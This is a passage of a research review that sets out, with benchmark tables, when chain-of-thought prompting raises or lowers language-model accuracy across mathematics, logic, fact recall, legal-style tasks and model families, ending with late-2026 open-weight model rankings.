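In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. Chain of thought raised the average score by 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without.

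They also ran 14 models on 20 question sets. Written reasoning raised every model's score on GSM8K, with gains ranging from 22.7 points for Llama-2-7B to 67.2 for Qwen2-7B. On the 13 sets that test knowledge, common sense or informal reasoning, only 59 of the 182 comparisons showed a significant gain. The direct answers began within about the first 60 characters of the reply, which left little room for the unrequested reasoning that Ariel and colleagues later found in many baselines.

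One of the informal sets, reading questions from the LSAT, is relevant to legal work. Ten models answered the questions after seeing examples that contained either answers only or written reasoning. The reasoning lowered the scores of eight models by 1.9 to 10.1 points, and only GPT-4o mini gained. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest loss, from 70.3% to 60.2%.

Sprague and colleagues then looked for a feature that identified the questions where chain of thought helped. The best one was whether the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign. The table gives the gain in points from zero-shot chain of thought and how much of that gain came from questions with an equals sign. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

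| Model | MMLU, total gain | From "=" questions | MMLU-Pro, total gain | From "=" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.1 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.5 | 2.9 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.6 | 2.0 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.9 | 1.8 | 11.4 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2-72B | 3.5 | 2.4 | 19.0 | 16.1 |

The paper's best-known figure, that these questions account for as much as 95% of the MMLU gain, is near the top of the range. Across the 14 models, the share ran from 9.8% to 100%, with a median of about 62%. On MMLU-Pro, the median was 89%.

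The gain from written reasoning is heavily concentrated in a small share of questions. Only 9.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU questions had an equals sign in the question or the reply, but they accounted for 2.9 points of the total gain. Accuracy therefore rose by about 30 points (2.9/0.096) on those questions and by about 3 on the rest. A team can't use the equals sign to decide in advance which questions need reasoning, because the sign may appear only in the reply.

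### Steps that depend on earlier steps

A language model runs the same number of layers for every token (28 in Qwen2.5-7B), however hard the question is. A model that must answer immediately has to fit the whole calculation into those layers, but if it can write down an intermediate result, it can read that result back and use all its layers again for the next step.

Chen, Peng and Wu proved a limit of this type in 2024. Take a model with L layers, H attention heads (the units that look up earlier text) of width d, and numbers stored in p bits. For a prompt of n tokens, the model can't carry out L dependent steps in a single pass if

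H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

For Qwen2.5-7B, the left side is 28 × 128 × 16 = 57,344. The theorem would apply only if the prompt had at least about 57,344^(2^112) tokens, which is impossible. It describes a real type of limit but can't be used to predict anything about ordinary questions.

In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) looked for the same limit in practice, using Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B. Direct answers could not exceed 32 tokens on most tests, or 64 on MATH. The table sorts the questions given to Qwen2.5-32B by their approximate number of steps, based on the equations or calculations in their solutions.

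| Steps | MATH, direct | MATH, chain of thought | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5% | 88.3% | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 31.0% | 88.4% | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 21.7% | 85.1% | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 15.4% | 82.7% | 7.1% | 92.9% |

Direct answers got much worse as the number of steps grew, while chain of thought lost only about 5 points. The last GSM8K row has just 14 questions, but the MATH column shows the same decline with more questions. Across the three models, chain of thought raised scores by 54 to 68 points on the two mathematics tests and by 0 to 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

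Kurtulush also tested whether the models had memorised GSM8K by giving them versions of the problems with different names and numbers. The gains were still 60 to 65 points. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of recording results from that of extra computing time, because chain-of-thought replies could run to 2,048 tokens. In the row-of-dots test by Wei and colleagues, described earlier, extra tokens without content barely helped, which suggests that the recorded results matter more in arithmetic.

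### A plan without the working

Sprague and colleagues tested whether a good plan brings most of the gain by itself, as it should if reasoning helps mainly by splitting a problem into parts. They separated the plan from its execution, as described in the section on planning. The scores below are for Llama-3.1-70B. ContextHub and FOLIO are sets of logic problems, and the solver for them is a theorem prover.

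| Prompt, all with examples | GSM8K | GSM8K with larger numbers | ContextHub | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 39.1% | 12.8% | 50.0% | 69.5% |
| Plan, then immediate answer | 42.2% | 15.8% | 53.5% | 72.9% |
| Plan, then written steps | 94.7% | 49.7% | 65.5% | 73.9% |
| Chain of thought | 96.1% | 47.8% | 67.5% | 72.4% |
| Plan, then solver | 94.4% | 68.0% | 91.7% | 70.0% |

On GSM8K, chain of thought gained 57.0 points over the direct answer, while a plan alone gained 3.1. Most of the benefit therefore came from carrying out the steps. A solver carried them out better than chain of thought on problems with larger numbers, where it scored 20.2 points higher, and on the formal logic problems in ContextHub, where it scored 24.2 points higher. The advantage of programs on company reports fits the same explanation.

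The solver did not help on every task. It scored slightly below chain of thought on ordinary GSM8K, where the arithmetic is easy. It also only works if the model translates the problem correctly. On FOLIO, 16.7% of the model's formal statements would not run, and those answers were replaced with random guesses.

Splitting a problem matters more in some logic tasks. On ContextHub, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 23.0% to 55.8% when it wrote out the facts and rules formally and then answered immediately, and to 73.0% with full chain of thought. On murder mysteries in which the culprit must have a motive, the means and an opportunity, chain of thought raised the scores of all 13 models with reported results, by 2.8 to 16.8 points. Legal rules with several conditions have a similar structure, so they might benefit too, although these tests contain no law. Chain of thought brought no overall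 improvement on MuSiQue, where each part of the question is a separate fact to look up.

### Recalling a fact

The 2024 results seem to imply that reasoning does nothing for factual knowledge. Two studies of newer models, both from 2026, found otherwise.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it when shown the passage it came from, and as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, with two wordings in each direction. A fact would be stored but not known if, for example, a model could complete a passage saying that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but couldn't name the band when asked who played their first gig there.

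GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% without reasoning. Reasoning helped models recall 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. The benefit is not limited to reasoning models, since GPT-4.1 and the open-weight Gemma 3 models reasoned in response to a chain-of-thought prompt. Reasoning less often produced a fact that the model had not stored, and Calderon and colleagues suspect that many of those answers were inferences or educated guesses.

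The multiple-choice format of older tests probably hid how much reasoning helps models recall facts. Calderon and colleagues found that models could pick the right answer from a list as easily for a reversed question as for a direct one, even when they struggled to produce the answer themselves. MMLU lists the possible answers, so a model rarely has to recall a fact unaided. Reasoning may therefore help more when a lawyer asks an open question about a statute than MMLU scores suggest, but neither study tested that.

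In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning helps a model recall these facts, mainly using Gemini 2.5 Flash. They replaced its reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of short factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Extra computation therefore helps this model even when the text has no content, whereas it did not help the older models that Wei and colleagues tested with dots. On the first set, the filler helped up to about 2,048 tokens and then became less useful.

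The content of the reasoning helped as well. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. The model did much better with these facts than with filler of the same length. For example, it gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered immediately, but the correct name after listing the first nine kings.

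But the model can also write false facts in its reasoning. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of replies with only true facts in their reasoning reached the correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Some of the gap arises because harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared replies to the same question.

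### An answer the program can read

The effect of format is clearest with worked examples. In Sprague and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-70B scored 85.6% on GSM8K with zero-shot chain of thought and 96.1% with worked examples. The scoring program could not read 10.5% of the zero-shot replies, compared with 0.1% of the replies with examples. Of the zero-shot replies it could read, about 95.6% were correct (85.6/0.895). Almost all of the 10.5-point gain therefore came from more readable answers, as Cheng and colleagues found for other models.

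Answer format can't explain the much larger gain of chain of thought over direct answers in arithmetic. Claude 3 Haiku was the worst case in these tests. On GSM8K, the program could not read 12.7% of its direct answers and 0.3% of its chain-of-thought replies. Even if every unreadable direct answer had been right, they would account for less than 13 points of the model's 66.5-point gain.

### When reasoning lowers accuracy

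Psychologists have found tasks on which people do worse when they put their thoughts into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, gave six such tasks to language models, and the models did consistently worse on three of them when they used chain of thought.

In the first task, the model saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden pattern, called an artificial grammar, and had to judge whether a new string fitted. In the second, it had to pick out a person's face from five similar ones. In the third, it learned to label ten vehicles over repeated rounds, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the label for 80% of the vehicles, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. GPT-4o learned every label in an average of 2.9 rounds when it answered directly and 12.5 with chain of thought. With chain of thought, it kept relying on the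 80% feature, and its accuracy stayed at about 8 out of 10. This disadvantage disappeared when a strongly worded prompt told the model to match the plates.

Chain of thought had mixed effects on the other three tasks, which included spotting a contradiction between two sentences and choosing the best apartment from a long list of features.

| Task, direct answer → chain of thought | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
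|---|---|---|
| Judging strings from a hidden grammar (guessing: 50%) | 87.5% → 64.4% | 65.9% → 57.1% |
| Matching a face (guessing: 20%) | 64.0% → 51.2% | not tested |
| Spotting a contradiction, first question set (guessing: 50%) | 53.2% → 93.9% | 55.6% → 81.6% |
| Choosing an apartment, closest choices | 47% → 45% | 42% → 6% |

Llama's sharp drop on the apartment task was mostly a formatting failure, since it often gave no answer after its reasoning. The paper's most-quoted loss, 36.3 points on the grammar task, compares OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview (57.7%) with GPT-4o answering directly (94.0%). Because these are different models, the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone. GPT-4o's 23.1-point loss when prompted to reason is better evidence.

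The vehicle result suggests that a model that writes out its reasoning may apply a general legal rule and overlook its exceptions. The parallel is loose because lawyers can state a statutory exception in words and give a reason for it, whereas the exceptions among the vehicles were arbitrary.

Newer models show similar losses on some tasks. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on single characters, such as recognising palindromes. With four examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 95.2% with its reasoning mode off and 88.6% with it on, while Gemma4-31B scored almost the same in both modes. For models that also take images, *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) reports that chain of thought brings little or no benefit on visual perception tasks and sometimes a loss, which agrees with the face result. In *BrainBench* (2026), longer reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker means but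 hurt on some trick questions, where the first answer was sometimes right.

Accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reviews one explanation, that errors build up over the steps. If a model makes an error in 1% of its steps and never corrects one, a 20-step solution is error-free 82% of the time (0.99^20) and a 100-step solution only 37% of the time. Real models correct some errors, so the true decline should be slower.

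### What each method should add

These explanations lead to a prediction for each of the five methods. The table separates measured results from inferences about specialist work.

| Method | Expected benefit | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot chain of thought | Carries out dependent steps and helps recall stored facts | Gains of 54 to 68 points on mathematics and under 5 on MMLU and ARC-Challenge | Larger gains on open legal or financial questions than on multiple-choice ones |
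| Few-shot chain of thought | Shows the answer format | Most of the advantage on mathematics disappears when the scoring is corrected | Examples may also teach a specialist procedure |
| Self-consistency | Removes slips that differ between replies | Larger gains on arithmetic than on science questions | A vote may find facts that the model recalls only sometimes |
| Plan-and-solve | Reduces missing steps | Fewer missing-step errors on GSM8K | More benefit on rules with several conditions |
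| Step-back prompting | Brings a stored principle into the text | Mixed results, and most of the remaining physics errors came after the principle | Less benefit where the model recalls the wrong legal rule |

When a question depends on a fact, voting across several replies helps mainly if the model has learned that fact. Suppose a model has learned the threshold in a tax rule but gives it in fewer than half of its replies. The correct threshold can still win the vote if the wrong figures rarely match each other. If the model never learned the threshold, it can only guess the correct figure by luck, and taking more replies will hardly ever make that figure win.

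The other methods have the same limit. A plan can include the step "find the threshold", and a step-back prompt can request the rule, but the model still has to produce the figure. If it writes a wrong one, the results of Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the final answer will more often be wrong too. An example containing the threshold would help, but as a reference text rather than a demonstration of reasoning. Supplying the articles of the Civil Code helped in this way with every prompt in the Chinese bar examination described earlier.

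The explanations only partly fit the legal results. In ContractNLI the clause is in the prompt, so the model can compare it with the statement step by step. CaseHOLD looks more like recall from a list, which would explain why reasoning helps little but not the large losses that Vaddi measured. Misread answers may explain some of those losses.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggests why reasoning models gained so little from most of these prompts. It tracked the chance of a correct final answer at each step of a reply. Switching on a reasoning mode raised the share of replies in which that chance was high throughout from 24% to 61%. Few additional replies started badly and recovered partway. Most of the benefit therefore came before the visible reply began, so instructions about the reply's layout could improve little.

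## How do the results change with a model's family, size and training?

Larger and newer models usually answer more questions correctly, but they do not reliably gain more from a prompt. When Ariel and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the same series, the larger ones gained more from chain of thought in three to eight of the eight series, depending on the test and the baseline. Training matters more than size. A model that has learned to reason by default gains almost nothing from being asked to reason step by step, although it can still respond strongly to other instructions, such as which standard to judge by.

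### Higher accuracy, smaller gain

Accuracy and the gain from chain of thought can move in opposite directions as models grow. Ariel and colleagues tested three models from Mistral's December 2025 release. Ministral 3 8B and 14B are dense models, while Mistral Large 3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. Each table cell gives accuracy with an answer-only prompt, then with zero-shot chain of thought, and the gain in brackets.

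| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 24.0% → 94.4% (+70.4) | 33.6% → 81.5% (+47.9) | 52.4% → 82.3% (+29.9) |
| Ministral 3 14B | 29.5% → 95.1% (+65.6) | 32.2% → 83.8% (+51.6) | 56.7% → 84.9% (+28.2) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 56.5% → 96.8% (+40.4) | 49.5% → 90.4% (+40.9) | 64.8% → 88.3% (+23.5) |

Mistral Large 3 had the highest accuracy with both direct and chain-of-thought prompts on all three tests, but it gained the least from chain of thought on each. GSM8K shows why, since all three models score about 95% there with chain of thought, so each extra point of direct accuracy reduces the gain by about a point. Choosing the model with the largest gain would therefore mean choosing the weakest of the three.

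Ariel and colleagues point out that these models differ in architecture and numerical precision as well as size, and that results from one model per size cannot establish a trend.

### Do larger models gain more?

In 2022, Wei and colleagues and Kojima and colleagues both reported that chain of thought helped larger models more. Ariel and colleagues retested this claim on eight series of models, each with at least two sizes from the same family and generation. For each series, they fitted a line to the gain against the logarithm of the parameter count, then counted how many of the lines rose. They also calculated how much the gain rose for each extra point of direct accuracy across all the models in their main test. This is the slope in the table.

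| Test | Series where gain rose with size, requested baseline | The same, forced baseline | Slope, requested baseline | Slope, forced baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | −0.32 | 0.34 |
| MATH-500 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0.03 | 1.07 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0.33 | 0.82 |

If size had no effect, each series would be about as likely to rise as to fall, so typically four of the eight would rise. Seven or more would rise by chance about 3.5% of the time, and six or more about 14% of the time. The claim therefore has fairly good support on BIG-Bench Hard and none on GSM8K. On MATH-500, the support depends on how the researchers obtained the direct answer.

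A related claim from 2022, that chain of thought harms small models, held up less well. Chain of thought reduced the smallest model's accuracy in at most three of the eight series on any test, with either baseline.

The slopes relate a model's gain from chain of thought to its capability, not its size. On MATH-500, a model whose forced answers are 10 points more accurate than another's gains about 10.7 points more from chain of thought. With requested answers, the same 10-point advantage corresponds to only 0.3 points of extra gain. Ariel and colleagues measured accuracy and gain with different prompt templates, because a template that happened to lower a model's direct score would also raise its gain, creating a false slope if used for both. Only three of the six slopes are clearly different from zero: the two for BIG-Bench Hard and the forced one for MATH-500.

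Most of the difference between the two baselines again comes from models reasoning without being asked. Using the earlier formula to correct the forced gains for the share of long answers accounted for 79 to 102% of the difference in slopes.

Ariel and colleagues also compared the gains with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The gains rose by 0.4 to 1.2 points for each index point across all three tests and both baselines, though the rise on GSM8K could be due to chance. A model's overall capability therefore seems to predict its gain somewhat better than its parameter count does.

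### Families and parameter counts

Preet and colleagues made the widest comparison of model families on specialist questions, using the same direct prompt on all ten of their question sets. The table lists the open-weight models that have a score on every set.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Built-in reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120, about 5 active | On | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 30, 3 active | On | 70.7% |
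| GPT-OSS-20B | 20, about 4 active | On | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | On | 63.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | about 400, 17 active | Off | 63.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675, 41 active | Off | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | Off | 53.1% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 24 | Off | 50.3% |
| Granite-4-h-small | not given | Off | 46.9% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 8 | Off | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 11 | Off | 35.0% |

Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on scored about 11 points above Llama-3.3-70B, which has nearly nine times as many parameters, and 26 points above Granite-3.3-8B, which is about the same size as Qwen3-8B. Differences below about 2 points could be chance.

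Preet and colleagues found their sharpest contrast within the Llama family. On nine question sets (3,569 questions), Llama-4-Maverick scored 62.4%, against 52.4% for Llama-3.1-405B and 50.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. Maverick correctly answered 645 questions that Llama-3.1-405B got wrong, and missed 287 that Llama-3.1-405B got right. Its 10-point lead over that model has a margin of error of under 2 points, calculated with the formula used for the step-back physics result.

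Maverick uses only 17 billion parameters per token but stores about 400 billion, so the two models need similar amounts of memory. The result therefore does not show that a small model beat a large one. Maverick is also newer, and Preet and colleagues attribute more influence to architecture, training data and recency than to size. Unrequested reasoning can't be ruled out as another factor, because the paper does not compare the models' reply lengths.

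This ranking measures accuracy only. Preet and colleagues average the effects of their eight prompts over each group of models, and their appendix does not break them down by model, so it is unclear from the study whether Llama models gain more from plan-and-solve than Mistral models do.

Other results suggest that a model's family is a poor guide to its gain from chain-of-thought prompting. On GSM8K, Ariel and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral Large 3 gained almost the same amount over requested answers, 38.8 and 40.4 points. Over forced answers, Llama gained 60.6 points and Mistral 40.6. Llama's two gains differ because it answered at length on 41% of the questions when the prompt asked for the answer alone, while Mistral almost never did. This rate also varied within the Llama family. The 8-billion-parameter version answered at length less often than the 70-billion version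 on GSM8K (27% against 41%) but more often on MATH-500 (11% against 8%). In law, the nine models that Vaddi tested on court precedents ranged from a loss of 37 points to a gain of 19 with the same prompt.

### Health records from wearable devices

In *WearableQA*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a large difference between open-weight and commercial models. They wrote 4,084 multiple-choice questions about the records of 200 real people, covering up to 500 days of measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps. Each question has ten options, so guessing scores 10%. Some questions require a calculation from the daily figures, such as how long a person's resting heart rate took to recover after a disturbance. Others ask what the figures imply about the person's health. The direct prompt and the chain-of-thought prompt differ only in their closing instruction.

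Chain of thought raised the scores of the eight open-weight models by an average of 2.3 points on questions about one signal and 3.0 points on questions that combine several. It raised the scores of Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model, by as much as 27 points on single-signal questions and 14 points on combined ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.9% on single-signal questions with chain of thought, so it must have scored about 38% when it answered directly.

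Larger open-weight models were more accurate, but not by much. With chain of thought, the Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters scored 19.6%, 23.8% and 29.2%, and the Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion scored 19.8%, 24.6% and 26.2%. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a newer model of about the same total size as the largest Gemma 3, scored 42.5%, which is 16 points higher. That difference is larger than the gap between the smallest and largest models in either family.

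The gains may be weak because some questions need a lot of arithmetic. Finding a trend across hundreds of daily figures takes far more calculation than a school word problem, and Llama-3.3-70B scored only 23.5% on the questions that need calculation, even with chain of thought. When Lee and colleagues let GPT-5.4 run Python code on the records, its overall score rose from 51.2% to 71.3%, and programs also improved results on company reports. They did not try this with the open-weight models.

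Chain of thought helped the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, partly because the model no longer overused one answer letter. When answering directly, it chose the same letter 51.5% of the time, although the correct letters were spread evenly. With chain of thought, its most common letter accounted for 13.5% of answers.

The contrast between commercial and open-weight models is consistent with the forced-baseline slopes, in which stronger models gained more. But the commercial models probably differ from the others in size, training data and release date together, so we can't separate the effects of these factors here.

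### Reasoning and ordinary versions of the same model

With some models, researchers can change the training or the mode while keeping most other things fixed. Ariel and colleagues ran eight models with built-in reasoning, and five of them rarely reached the reply limit that distorted the averages described earlier. The table compares built-in reasoning with a prompted chain of thought for these five models.

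| Model | MATH-500, prompted chain of thought | MATH-500, built-in reasoning | GSM8K, prompted chain of thought | GSM8K, built-in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.1% | 92.9% | 94.0% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.8% | 97.5% | 94.8% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 87.3% | 97.3% | 95.2% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.9% | 97.0% | 94.1% | 96.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.0% | 98.6% | 95.8% | 95.5% |

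Built-in reasoning raised the Qwen3 models' scores by 8 to 10 points on competition problems but made little difference on school arithmetic. The comparison slightly favours built-in reasoning because the prompted replies had a much lower length limit.

Reasoning models do not outperform ordinary models on every kind of task. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning and ordinary versions of OLMo-3.1-32B and of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with each pair trained from the same base model. (The paper's text gives the Qwen reasoning model 80 billion parameters, but its results tables give 30 billion.) The models judged 200 short inferences and were scored on agreement with everyday judgement.

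Everyday judgement and textbook logic give the same verdict on 80 of the inferences, and nearly all the models gave that verdict nearly every time. The table covers the other 120, where everyday judgement and logic disagree. For example, standard logic allows the conclusion "You are obliged to tell the truth or lie" from "You are obliged to tell the truth", which sounds wrong to most people. Most people conclude from "You may have cake or fruit" that they may have cake, which standard logic does not allow. The right-hand column gives results for a prompt that also included an instruction to answer by everyday interpretation and consider what people would naturally infer.

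| Model | Agreement with everyday judgement | With the everyday instruction |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B, reasoning | 30.6% | 74.7% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, ordinary, chain of thought | 46.1% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning | 27.5% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, ordinary, chain of thought | 59.2% | 80.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning | 8.9% | 48.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ordinary, chain of thought | 70.3% | 75.3% |

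Without the instruction, both reasoning models matched everyday judgement much less often than their ordinary counterparts did. Ozeki and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for formal logic. In the printed replies, the Qwen reasoning model worked through the logical form of a statement, while the ordinary version focused on what the statement would mean in practice.

Among the ordinary models, chain of thought, compared with direct answers, raised agreement in these 120 cases by 11 points for OLMo and 6 for Llama but lowered it by 12 for Qwen.

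The test has no legal texts, but its patterns about permission and obligation are close to ones that lawyers read every day. A model that treats "the tenant may keep a cat or a dog" as a logical formula might deny that the tenant may keep a cat. The labels come from the logic and linguistics literature and the researchers' own selection, and Ozeki and colleagues say a large survey of human judgements is still needed.

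### What a prompt can add to a model that already reasons

The everyday instruction raised the OLMo reasoning model's agreement by 44 points, putting it ahead of the ordinary version, and the Qwen reasoning model's by 48. When instructed to use strict formal logic, the reasoning models instead gave the formal verdict in 93 to 99% of the 120 cases. In tests by Preet and colleagues, requests to reason changed reasoning models' scores by about half a point or less. Such requests probably have little effect because these models reason anyway, whereas the other instructions specify which standard applies, which the models can't determine from the task. A vaguer prompt, which asked the model to decide for itself whether logic and everyday reasoning diverged, had inconsistent effects.

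A prompt can also change how much a model reasons. In *HRBench*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models that let users switch off or limit the reasoning. Their prompt told each model to judge how hard a problem was, answer simple problems at once or with little thought, and work through complex ones step by step. They tested the models on MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and two sets of programming problems.

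The table gives differences in average accuracy, in points. It leaves out the averages themselves because the printed ones for Qwen3.5-9B are all ten points lower than its five separate scores imply. This error does not affect the differences.

| Model | Total parameters | Gain from switching reasoning on | Further change with the effort prompt | Tokens per question, always reasoning → effort prompt |
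|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 billion | −6.9 | +1.4 | 26,600 → 29,200 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | −1.5 | +6.7 | 16,400 → 12,400 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | +11.9 | −3.5 | 19,700 → 4,000 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 36 billion | +24.5 | −5.2 | 13,500 → 8,200 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | +3.7 | +7.3 | 3,200 → 3,300 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.1 trillion | +1.6 | +6.9 | 8,900 → 7,400 |

Neither the gain from reasoning nor the gain from the effort prompt follows model size. Reasoning helped the two mid-sized models most, and they were the only two that the effort prompt made less accurate, though GPT-OSS-20B used a fifth of the tokens with that prompt. Differences in how reasoning is controlled may explain part of this, because GPT-OSS has levels of effort, Seed-OSS has a token budget, and the other four models have a simple on/off switch.

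The two Qwen models' losses from reasoning look odd, and a plausible cause is replies that run on until they reach the length limit. Ariel and colleagues had to leave Qwen3.5-9B out of their test of built-in reasoning because 83% of its trial replies reached the limit. An effort prompt that shortens such replies would raise the score by letting more of them finish. That can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek-V3.1 gained 7.3 points with replies of the same average length.

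On the graduate science questions of GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3.5-9B scored 53.0% with reasoning off, 54.5% with reasoning on and 63.1% with the effort prompt. The effort prompt's 8.6-point gain over reasoning on amounts to 17 of the 198 questions. If those two settings gave different results on a third of the questions, the margin of error would be about 8 points, and the gain would only just exceed it.

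Ning and colleagues reran a published variant of self-consistency that votes across several replies and takes the reasoning in each into account. It raised Qwen3.5-9B's average by 12.5 points over a single reasoning reply but used about five times as many tokens. Chain of Draft, a prompt that asks for very short reasoning notes, used 80% fewer tokens but scored 6.9 points lower.

A prompt can also supply knowledge that the model lacks, as the formula library did for DeepSeek-R1 on hard finance questions.

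### The leading open-weight models of late 2026

The strongest open-weight model at the start of December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It is also the largest in the world by parameter count, according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated on 3 December that one of the best closed models had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The same estimate put Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

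Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, ranks open-weight models by a combined score:

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | 552 billion | 16 billion | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z AI | 753 billion | 40 billion | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 594 billion | 17 billion | 31 |
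| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 1 trillion | 42 billion | 30 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash 1019 | InclusionAI | 560 billion | 25 billion | 30 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 1.1 trillion | 52 billion | 26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | 27 billion | 27 billion | 20 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is the only one of these models tested in the studies by Ariel, Preet, Ning, Lee, Ozeki and their colleagues. For several of the others, the studies tested older models from the same families, including Kimi-K2.5, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3.6-27B.

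DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 97.0% on both GSM8K and MATH-500 with zero-shot chain of thought. On MATH-500, it gained 25.5 points over requested answers and 40.4 over forced ones, compared with median gains of 31.0 and 43.6 for the 29 smaller models. The gap was wider on GSM8K, where it gained 25.8 and 27.8 points, compared with medians of 50.6 and 59.0. Like Mistral Large 3, it had less room to improve because its direct answers were already strong. It got 71% of the questions right on both tests when the prompt asked for the answer alone. On the Wikipedia questions of HotpotQA, it gained 0.8 points over requested answers.

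Ariel and colleagues ran the model with its reasoning mode off, while Artificial Analysis lists it at its "Max" setting. Asking the model to reason will probably add very little at that setting, as Preet and colleagues found for the four reasoning models they tested.
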